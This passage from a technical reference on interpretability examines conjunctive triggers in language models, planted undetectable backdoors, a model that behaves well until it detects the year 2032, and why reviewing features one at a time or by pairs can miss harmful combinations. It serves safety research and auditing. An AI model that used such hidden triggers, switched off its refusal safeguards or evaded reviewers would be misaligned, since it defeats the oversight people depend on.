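Bhagat and colleagues therefore think the network did better by fitting the mixing term. They haven't fully explained how, since weights they derived from **R** alone also beat the naive solution but had a higher error than the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the main curves come from single training runs with no error bars.

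Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a version that does seem to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection, so there was no mixing term for the network to use. The network still handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it handled all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Every other exponent they tried above 2 gave a similar result.

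The exponent applied to the errors can determine whether a network does better by ignoring a feature or by sharing neurons between features. Suppose a network can either ignore one of two features, with errors of 0 and 1, or share its neurons between them, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 if it ignores one feature and 1.28 if it shares, so ignoring one is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing is better (calculation for this reference).

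In the trained network, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. To test whether the sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied one input's activity onto another input's set. For every pair of inputs with sets of the same size, the second input's output became the strongest. A network built from the sets and only three other numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. The naive solution's loss was about 28 times as high.

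This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the network has a single layer and its outputs are systematically too small. It was also trained to minimize the fourth power of its error, unlike language models, and its task was to compute ReLUs, not conjunctions.

Networks can compute conjunctions in more than one way. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of sparse inputs with a limited number of neurons, and describes the resulting circuits as dense. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron instead reads only a subset of the inputs. Adler and Shavit's method uses a dedicated set of neurons for each AND, and they report that later work found it in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

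Evidence from language models is indirect. A network that computes in superposition over many layers must correct small errors before they build up. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output, and call it weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a separate study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports error correction specific to individual features in large language models. But a model could also correct errors in features it only stores, without computing any conjunctions in superposition.

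## Behaviours triggered only by a combination of features

If a network can represent billions of conjunctions, some of them could be harmful. A behaviour has a conjunctive trigger if it appears only when several features, each harmless alone, are active together. Suppose a company uses a language model to pay its invoices. The model correctly handles invoices in Portuguese, invoices from shipping firms and invoices dated 29 February, but it pays ten times the amount due when an invoice has all three properties. The features for Portuguese, shipping and leap days all have ordinary uses.

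If each of the three features is either on (1) or off (0), the overpayment is the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Switching on only one or two of the features has no effect, so this interaction is harder to notice than the one in the earlier output *a* + *b* + 3*ab*, where each feature had some effect alone.

### Accidental and planted triggers

Some triggers could arise by accident, because training does not directly shape what a model does with combinations that never occur in its training text. Interference alone can create them. If 30 million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the seven that overlap most with a given target typically push its reading above 0.5 when all are active, although none contributes more than about 0.09. If each of the seven fires independently on one token in 100,000, they are all active on one token in 10³⁵ (calculations for this reference), so only somebody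 who searched for this combination would see it.

Accidents seem more likely to cause simple failures than complex ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by chance. A simple failure, such as a wrong payment or a missed refusal, may need only one feature to fire at the wrong time.

Other triggers are planted, and researchers have trained models that respond only to a combination of triggers. Whoever plants a trigger can also supply the input that activates it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are undetectable by any efficient algorithm.

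A third possibility is that a model behaves well during training so that it can do harm later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a trigger that nobody planted but that did not arise by chance.

Undetectable triggers can exist, but that doesn't show that real models contain them. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that techniques for catching deception in some programs almost certainly exist too. The practical questions are which will come first and whether screening will take few enough resources to be practical.

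### The argument against reviewing features one at a time

The argument has three premises:

1. A reviewer examines every feature in the dictionary separately, and each one passes.
2. The harmful behaviour depends on a set of features and doesn't appear unless the whole set is active.
3. There are too many sets to test them all.

A review of individual features can therefore pass a harmful model. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a similar argument by comparing features to atoms. How dangerous atoms are individually is a poor guide to how dangerous they are in combination.

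Premise 1 is realistic because a reviewer can't reject every suspicious feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking and treacherous turns, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. They warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A reviewer who accepts features because they have ordinary uses will also accept features for Portuguese, shipping and leap days.

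Whether a feature passes also depends on how the reviewer tests it. Suppose a harmful unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2), so it fires only when all three features have their usual activity of 1. Setting *a* alone to 1 does nothing, but setting it to 5 gives the unit an activity of 3. Templeton and colleagues held some features at five or ten times their maximum activity to see how the model's behaviour changed. Doing this to each feature in turn would expose a simple trigger like this one without testing any combinations, but it could miss triggers whose features have a capped effect or act through attention. It might also raise many false alarms, because ordinary text never produces such extreme activity.

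**Premise 2** is true of any conjunctive trigger by definition, but nobody knows how much harmful behaviour takes this form. Ma, Mei and Sala found that removing features from ordinary prompts often had nearly additive effects. That is mildly reassuring, but such experiments can't detect a combination that none of the prompts contains.

**Premise 3** follows from the counts. Some designs test many pairs of features at once, but a trigger can require three or more features, and a dictionary of 30 million features has 4.5 × 10²¹ triples.

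### Why rare combinations disappear from averages

Leaving a combination off the list because it is rare may not be safe, since a large service can still encounter it. Suppose each feature fires independently on one token in 100,000, close to the average rate in Haiku's largest dictionary. The table shows how often a given set of features would be active together in the 16 billion tokens used to train that dictionary, and in a service that processes a trillion tokens a day.

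The last column gives the number of harmful sets that a model could still contain, at 95% confidence, after someone has tested it on 16 billion tokens and found no harm (calculations for this reference). This assumes that the tester would recognise harm whenever it occurred.

| Features in the set | Times active in 16 billion tokens | At a trillion tokens a day | Harmful sets that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
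| 1 | 160,000 | 10 million times a day | None |
| 2 | 1.6 | 100 times a day | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000016 | Once in about 3 years | 190,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Once in about 270,000 years | 19 billion |

The test works well for pairs but does not rule out a huge number of larger sets. Each harmful triple would be active only about once in three years, but 190,000 of them would together cause about 190 incidents a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues similarly argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query a model billions of times a day.

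Average loss is even less sensitive. A harmful triple that changes the loss by 10 nats whenever it is active adds only 10⁻¹⁴ nats to the average, so an average error of 0.0001 nats could include the effects of 10 billion such triples. If the triple raises a logit by 10, and the logit otherwise has a variance of 1, the triple accounts for only about one part in 10 trillion of the logit's variance (calculations for this reference).

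A model can therefore look sparse on average and still contain the trigger. Co-activation counts and scores such as ERA would not detect the trigger if its target never fires in the sample, and even the *p*-biased expansion would show too little variation to reveal it.

A trigger can combine features from different domains, so studying one kind of text at a time doesn't solve this problem. Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy models that features occurring together often have perpendicular directions, which might make a model easier to understand within a narrow domain. They doubted this would be enough for safety, because safety claims must hold for all inputs, including kinds the model has never seen.

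Assuming that features are independent can also make a trigger seem much rarer than it is. The Alignment Research Center describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only when an action scores too high in 20 directions at once. If each score depends on a feature that is active 1% of the time, the probability of a report is 10⁻⁴⁰ when the features are independent, but 1% when a common cause activates all 20 (calculation for this reference).

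The centre's researchers want to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal structure, without having to find an input that causes the catastrophe. In their experiments, they had not yet done better than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs more likely to cause the event. Hilton reports tests on transformers with only one to four layers.

Hilton also warns that rare failures can become much more common when conditions change. A feature that represents the current year being 2032 might fire on almost no text today but on nearly all text in 2032. If it went from firing on one token in 100,000 to firing on every token, any triple that included it would become 100,000 times as frequent (calculation for this reference).

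### Tracing back from consequential outputs

The main reply is that a reviewer can avoid testing every set by starting with the few outputs that could do serious harm, such as commands to send money or delete files, and tracing their inputs backward. With 1,000 such outputs and 100 inputs each, there are 100,000 connections to review, compared with 450 trillion possible pairs. At a minute per connection, one person could review them in about ten months (calculation for this reference).

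The list of a target's inputs covers triggers with any number of features, because any combination that acts directly on the target has to use those inputs. A reviewer can also use the list without having text that contains the trigger, since virtual weights are the same for every prompt. In the invoice example, the reviewer would start with the feature that sets the payment and ask why the features for Portuguese, shipping and leap days all feed into it.

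The targets should also include safeguards, because a combination of features can do harm by switching a safeguard off. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, studied Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal to explain how to make an illegal drug. They found that the earlier feature with the most influence on the word "cannot" in the refusal was one for texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. A reviewer could look for combinations that suppress this feature.

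Working backward from the answer can also find features that are hard to spot from their activity. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it correctly answered Sacramento. The feature for California was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but it was only the 97th most active. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by an estimate calculated backward from the answer. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. It also involved only features that were active on one prompt, whereas a safety review would have to consider inactive ones too.

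### When tracing back can fail

Tracing back works only if the harmful behaviour passes through a feature in the dictionary. The logits of individual tokens can always serve as targets, but misleading advice or a subtle flaw in a program consists of ordinary tokens. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that the dangerous properties of a model are high-level abilities, such as hacking or awareness of its own situation, rather than low-level features. A model could also follow harmful instructions in a document, in which case part of the explanation lies outside the model.

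Dictionaries are least likely to have features for rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Their results suggest that a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By that rule, it would need about 10¹⁵ live features to have one for a triple that occurs once in 10¹⁵ tokens (calculation for this reference). The reviewer therefore can't expect the dictionary to have a feature for the trigger itself, and has to hope that it has one for the harmful action, which may also occur in ordinary text.

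The Alignment Research Center raises a related problem. The text used to train an SAE is unlikely to contain catastrophic inputs, and even if it did, the training objective would average over all inputs. A feature for lethality might be very useful for predicting a catastrophe but almost useless for reconstructing typical activations, so learning it would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

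The second condition is that each target has few inputs. If the 1,000 targets had 620 inputs each, the review would take about five years. If they had 360,000 each, the higher of the earlier estimates for Haiku, it would take 3,000 person-years. Reviewers may also need to trace back a second step if the trigger's features act on the target through an intermediate feature that looks harmless. Even with only 100 inputs per feature, a second step could add 10 million connections and a third step a billion (calculations for this reference).

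The inputs also have to stand out from interference. If a trigger's features contribute equally, the more features the trigger has, the less each has to contribute to reach the threshold. The next table shows how many features would contribute at least as much as one of the trigger's features through interference alone, assuming a threshold of 0.5 and a dictionary of 30 million features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions (calculations for this reference).

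| Features in the trigger | Contribution needed from each | Features that reach it through interference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | Almost certainly none |
| 5 | 0.10 | Almost certainly none |
| 8 | 0.06 | 950 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 21,000 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 1.6 million |

With random directions, a trigger of up to five features would be easy to pick out by the size of its weights. Real directions aren't random, and the overlap between real and interference weights in the toy networks suggests that interference could hide triggers this small too. At ten features, the trigger's connections are hidden among 21,000 others that are at least as strong. The features with those connections form more than 10³⁶ sets of ten, any of which could activate the target. A reviewer could add up the weights and show that some combination crosses the threshold, but the same would be true of nearly every target in a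 harmless model.

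## The cost of checking every pair and triple

When a harmful output can't be traced to a short list of inputs, the alternative is to check every combination of features. For a dictionary of 30 million features, some kinds of check take a few hours on one chip, and others take far more computing than anyone has.

### Four operations and their prices

**Calculating the weights.** A virtual weight is an inner product of two vectors. If each vector has 4,096 entries, this takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or 8,192 operations. A full table has 9 × 10¹⁴ entries:

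9 × 10¹⁴ × 8,192 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

Cost figures from Ameisen and colleagues imply that an H100, a common AI chip, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 50% efficiency. At that rate, one chip would finish the table in about four hours, which would cost about $12 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

Storing the table of pairwise weights would take 1.8 petabytes, which would fill 60 drives of 30 terabytes each. Writing it to disk at 10 gigabytes a second would take 50 hours, so it is easier to recalculate weights when someone needs them. Storing a two-byte number for each of the 4.5 × 10²¹ triples would take 9 zettabytes, or 300 million of these drives.

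**Testing each pair.** Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters. It needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, or 2 × 10¹⁰. Removing every pair of features in turn and running a million tokens each time would take

4.5 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 9 × 10³⁰ operations

A million H100s would need about 570 years. This is far more computation than any published training run has used. A million tokens would also be too few, because two average features in Haiku's dictionary, if independent, would be active together on an expected total of only about 0.00006 tokens.

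At a dollar per million tokens, having a language model read 1,000 tokens about each pair would cost a tenth of a cent per pair, or $450 billion for all 450 trillion pairs. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a million, people would have 450 million false alarms to check.

The same prices look very different for single features (calculations for this reference, here and above).

| Operation | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
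|---|---|---|---|
| Store a two-byte number for each | 60 megabytes | 1.8 petabytes | 9 zettabytes |
| Remove each and run a million tokens | 6 × 10²³ operations | 9 × 10³⁰ operations | 9 × 10³⁷ operations |
| Have a language model read about each | $30,000 | $450 billion | $4.5 quintillion |

Testing each feature on its own would cost about $1 million at the assumed rent, and testing every pair would cost about $15 trillion. Calculating the weights takes little compute because it uses only the model's parameters and the dictionary. But researchers must run the model on text to find out what a weight does, and have a person or an automated system interpret what it means.

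Larger dictionaries don't change this. Calculating the weights for a billion features would take about 4,600 hours on one H100. Ameisen and colleagues also consider calculating the weights that pass through every attention head. For 1,000 heads and 30 million features, this would produce 1,000 tables and require 1.8 exabytes of storage (calculations for this reference). They point out that these weights would be useful only to someone who also knew where each head attends, and would leave out effects that pass through several heads in a row.

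Testing a sample takes much less compute. Olah and colleagues think researchers could apply their compute-intensive definitions of interference to a small number of weights in a real model, and use the results to judge scores that are easier to compute. On the assumptions above, removing 10,000 random pairs would take about 111 hours on one H100. If none had an appreciable joint effect, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of pairs do. As many as 135 billion pairs could still have such an effect, and researchers would not know which ones (calculations for this reference).

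Gradients can also reduce the number of tests. Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effects of interventions without running each one. But this method predicts a separate effect for each feature and adds the predictions together. It therefore estimates the interaction between any two features, which the test was supposed to measure, as zero.

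### What the dictionaries cost

Training a dictionary takes much more computation than multiplying out its weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much computation it takes to train CLTs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

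Even with vectors of 4,096 entries, calculating every virtual weight in either dictionary would take less than a ten-thousandth of these operations.

Ameisen and colleagues don't report how much compute it took to train Haiku's largest dictionary, which has 30 million features and used about 16 billion training tokens. If training compute is proportional to features times tokens, a dictionary of that size for a model like Gemma 2 9B would take about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, or 123,000 H100 hours. Computing its table of weights would take about 1/30,000 as much compute, while testing every pair would take about 40 million times as much (calculations for this reference).

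### Checking only what fires together

The simplest way to cut the cost is to test a pair only on tokens where both features are active. Haiku's 16 billion training tokens contain about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ occurrences of active pairs. Testing each occurrence on its own token would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a million times fewer than before. This would still cost around $15 million at the assumed rental price, and it would miss effects on later tokens (calculations for this reference). The average pair would get just one test, and pairs that are never active together in the text would get none.

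A similar shortcut could help researchers train sparsely connected CLTs, which learn which virtual weights to keep. Drori proposed calculating only the weights between features active on the current token, rather than holding the whole table in memory as the obvious method does. With 235 active features, that is at most 55,225 weights per token instead of 9 × 10¹⁴.

Removing weights can change which features are active. Drori's shortcut relies on the ordinary dictionary to choose the active features, so the sparsely connected version can't run alone. A compromise is to calculate the weights into about 100 times as many candidate features, the ones that came closest to activating in the ordinary dictionary. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 5.5 billion weights, or 11 gigabytes (calculation for this reference). The compromise still assumes that removing weights never activates a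 feature outside the candidates.

Frequent-itemset mining extends counting to larger sets. Retailers use it to find products that customers often buy together. It relies on the fact that a set can't occur more often than any of its subsets:

1. Choose a minimum count, and drop every feature that occurs less often.
2. Count pairs of the remaining features, and drop those below the minimum.
3. Count a triple only if all three of its pairs have survived, and continue in the same way for larger sets.

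If a pair must occur at least 1,000 times in 16 billion tokens to be kept, at most 440 billion of Haiku's pairs can qualify, because all the pairs together occur only 4.4 × 10¹⁴ times. The real number may be much lower, because an average feature occurs about 125,000 times in this text, and two independent features that common would occur together only about once.

Near-identical features can make the list grow very long again. If 30 features fire together on the same 1,000 tokens, every subset of them meets the minimum, which makes more than a billion sets (calculations for this reference). Some methods list only the largest set in such a group. A more basic limitation is the assumption that important combinations are common. The mining would discard the invoice trigger early, even if the text contained an example of it.

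### Searching for large weights

Another approach is to look for large weights without calculating the small ones. This is a form of nearest-neighbour search, because the inner product of two vectors of fixed length is large when they point in similar directions.

Locality-sensitive hashing is a common way to avoid comparing every pair of vectors. In one version, the computer draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane each vector lies on. Vectors that lie on the same side of every plane go into the same bucket, and the computer compares only vectors that share a bucket. It then repeats the process with new planes to catch pairs it missed.

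With 20 planes, two perpendicular vectors share a bucket about once in a million attempts. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 do so 4.5% of the time, so a few dozen repeats will probably find them. But at a similarity of 0.1, the rate is only about one in 300,000, or 3.4 times the rate for perpendicular vectors (calculations for this reference). *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen, 2015) calls this the curse of weak outliers. As the target similarity falls, the computation needed for hashing approaches that of comparing every pair.

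This is a problem for virtual weights because useful ones may be small. Even a perfect search would also return many large interference weights.

### Finding a correlated pair without comparing every pair

A different method depends much less on similarity. It comes from the light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1988. Many light bulbs flicker on and off at random, except that two tend to agree, and the task is to find those two.

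Comparing every pair of *n* flickering bulbs to find two that are correlated takes about *n*² steps. Gregory Valiant (2012) reduced this to about *n*^1.62 in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*. His method works however weak the correlation is, as long as its strength stays fixed while *n* grows and the flickering is recorded for long enough.

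1. **Expand.** Replace each bulb's record with products of its entries. If each product has three factors, the correlation between two records becomes its cube, so weak correlations shrink much more than strong ones. A random sample of the products is enough.
2. **Group.** Divide the bulbs into random groups, give each bulb a random sign, and add up the records in each group.
3. **Compare groups.** Use fast matrix multiplication to calculate the inner product of every two group totals.
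4. **Search.** Wherever the result is unusually large, compare the individual bulbs in those two groups.

Suppose 30 million records are divided into groups of about 311. This leaves about 9 billion pairs of groups to compare instead of 9 × 10¹⁴ pairs of records. Suppose also that one pair of records has a correlation of 0.5 and all others have correlations of magnitude 1/64. Without expansion, the other pairs add noise of about 4.9 to the comparison between two groups, which hides the 0.5. Cubing the correlations reduces the signal to 0.125 and the noise to about 0.001. These figures, calculated for this reference, ignore errors from sampling the products.

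Karppa and colleagues combined the expansion and grouping steps, which lowered the exponent to about 1.58. Alman and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*, still give this as the best known exponent, although hashing is faster for correlations above about 0.26. They also explain that practical programs usually have to build on multiplying very small matrices. Their method of this kind has an exponent of 1.797, down from the previous best of 1.872. For 30 million records, an exponent of 1.58 means about 1,300 times fewer steps than *n*², while 1.797 means only 33 times fewer (calculated for this report, ignoring constant factors).

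These exponents apply when one pair stands out from random noise. For more general data, Valiant's method requires all but about *n*^1.3 pairs to be weakly correlated. With 30 million features, that allows about 5 billion exceptions. The saving also depends on the gap between the strong correlations and the rest. Suppose a researcher wants to find every pair of feature directions with a similarity of at least 0.5, and nearly all other pairs are below 0.1. After the vectors are rounded to +1s and −1s, as the method requires, the formulas from Karppa and colleagues give a saving over *n*² of a factor of about 20. With a target of 0.2, the factor is less than four (calculations for this reference, with the same idealisation).

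Karppa and colleagues also show that this loss is probably unavoidable. If a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true, no method can guarantee a fixed improvement on the exponent of 2 as the gap closes. Computing the whole table of correlations takes at least *n*² steps, because the table has that many entries.

Calculating the full table of virtual weights takes only four hours, so a faster search for the large ones would save little time. Valiant's method could help more with larger sets of features. If a label is the parity of *k* features, the product of half of those features correlates with the product of the label and the other half. Finding the set then means finding a correlated pair, which takes about *n*^(0.8*k*) steps instead of *n*ᵏ, even when some labels are wrong. For three of 30 million features, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷ steps, compared with 4.5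 × 10²¹ triples (calculation for this reference). But Valiant's theorem is for large *k* and assumes that each feature is on half the time.

### Twenty-nine tests for every pair

Software testing poses a similar problem, because a program may have many settings and some errors appear only when particular settings occur together. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe covering arrays, which test many combinations at once. Each row of the array is a test that turns each setting on or off. In an array of strength 2, for any two settings, each of the four on/off combinations appears in at least one test.

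Four tests are enough for three switches.

| Test | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

The number of tests needed grows very slowly with the number of switches. *N* tests can cover every on/off setting of every pair among as many as C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) switches, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N* rounded up. Katona and, separately, Kleitman and Spencer proved this in 1973, according to *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011). The limit is about 20 million switches with 28 tests and 37,442,160 with 29, so 29 tests are enough for 30 million switches (calculation for this reference).

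Every switch is off in the array's first test. Each switch is on in exactly 15 of the other 28 tests, and no two switches have the same set of 15. For any two switches, each is therefore on in some test where the other is off. Both are on in at least two tests, because 15 + 15 is two more than 28.

Covering larger sets also takes a manageable number of tests. By a formula in the survey, 424 random tests have at least a 99% chance of covering all eight settings of every triple among 30 million switches, and about 173,000 have the same chance of covering every setting of every set of ten (calculations for this reference). If features could be set independently, like switches, those 173,000 tests would very likely activate every possible trigger of up to ten features.

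However, each test turns on about half of the switches, and no text activates 15 million features at once. Forcing them on would put the model in a state unlike any it normally reaches, so its output would probably mean little. A failure would also be hard to trace, because each test switches on more than 10¹⁴ pairs. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most software errors involve only a few settings, but a program usually still works when a tester changes many settings at once.

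Checking every pair or triple takes far more tests if only 235 features can be on at a time, as on an average Haiku token. Each test then turns on both features in only 27,495 of the 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, so checking them all takes at least 1.6 × 10¹⁰ tests. Schönheim's bound, described in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*, gives the same figure. For triples, the minimum is about 2 × 10¹⁵ tests (calculations for this reference). A theorem by Rödl implies that the best possible set of tests comes close to these minimums if the dictionary is large enough.

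The minimum for pairs happens to be about the number of tokens used to train Haiku's largest dictionary. Real text repeats pairs, so seeing every pair would take more tokens than the minimum. If features fired independently and equally often, it would take about 550 billion tokens (calculation for this reference), and rare features would raise that number much further. Even then, the researcher would only have seen each pair active, usually once and alongside 233 other features, and would not know whether the pair had a joint effect.

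### Explaining one prompt at a time

Because of these costs, researchers have mostly given up on covering every combination and explain individual prompts instead. Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show the connections between the features active on one prompt. Olah and colleagues say they studied these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

To build a graph, a computer runs one backward pass through the model for each active feature, with attention held fixed. Each pass gives the direct contribution of every earlier feature to that one. The number of passes is proportional to the number of active features, not the number of pairs. A 20-token Haiku prompt requires about 4,700 passes. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that takes about four seconds on one H100. A longer prompt has more active features, and each pass takes longer, so the graph for a prompt ten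 times as long takes about 100 times as long to build (calculations for this reference). For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and explore only the most influential features until the graph reaches a chosen size.

They then prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each connection and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If **A** is the resulting table of connections, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

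**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

where **I** is the identity matrix. Keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output typically cuts the number of connections about 500-fold. For the 5 million possible connections in the 20-token example, that would leave about 10,000 (calculation for this reference).

Influence takes less computation than testing pairs and is a fairly good substitute. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features and measured the change in later ones, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72. Pruning the graph also loses information. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 27 lowered the graph's completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains.

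A graph includes only features that are active on its prompt, so it can't show that a feature would have been active if another had not suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing pairs of similar prompts. To study how Haiku distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, for example, they used one prompt about Michael Jordan and another about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when researchers already have an idea of what to vary.

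A graph also doesn't show what the model would do on a prompt that nobody has examined. Making graphs for a million 20-token prompts would cost only about $3,000 in computing at the assumed rental price, but those prompts would show at most 0.12% of all possible pairs active on the same token. If a trigger needed three independent features to be active on the same token, and each was active on one token in 100,000, it would have about a one in 50 million chance of appearing anywhere in the million prompts (calculations for this reference).
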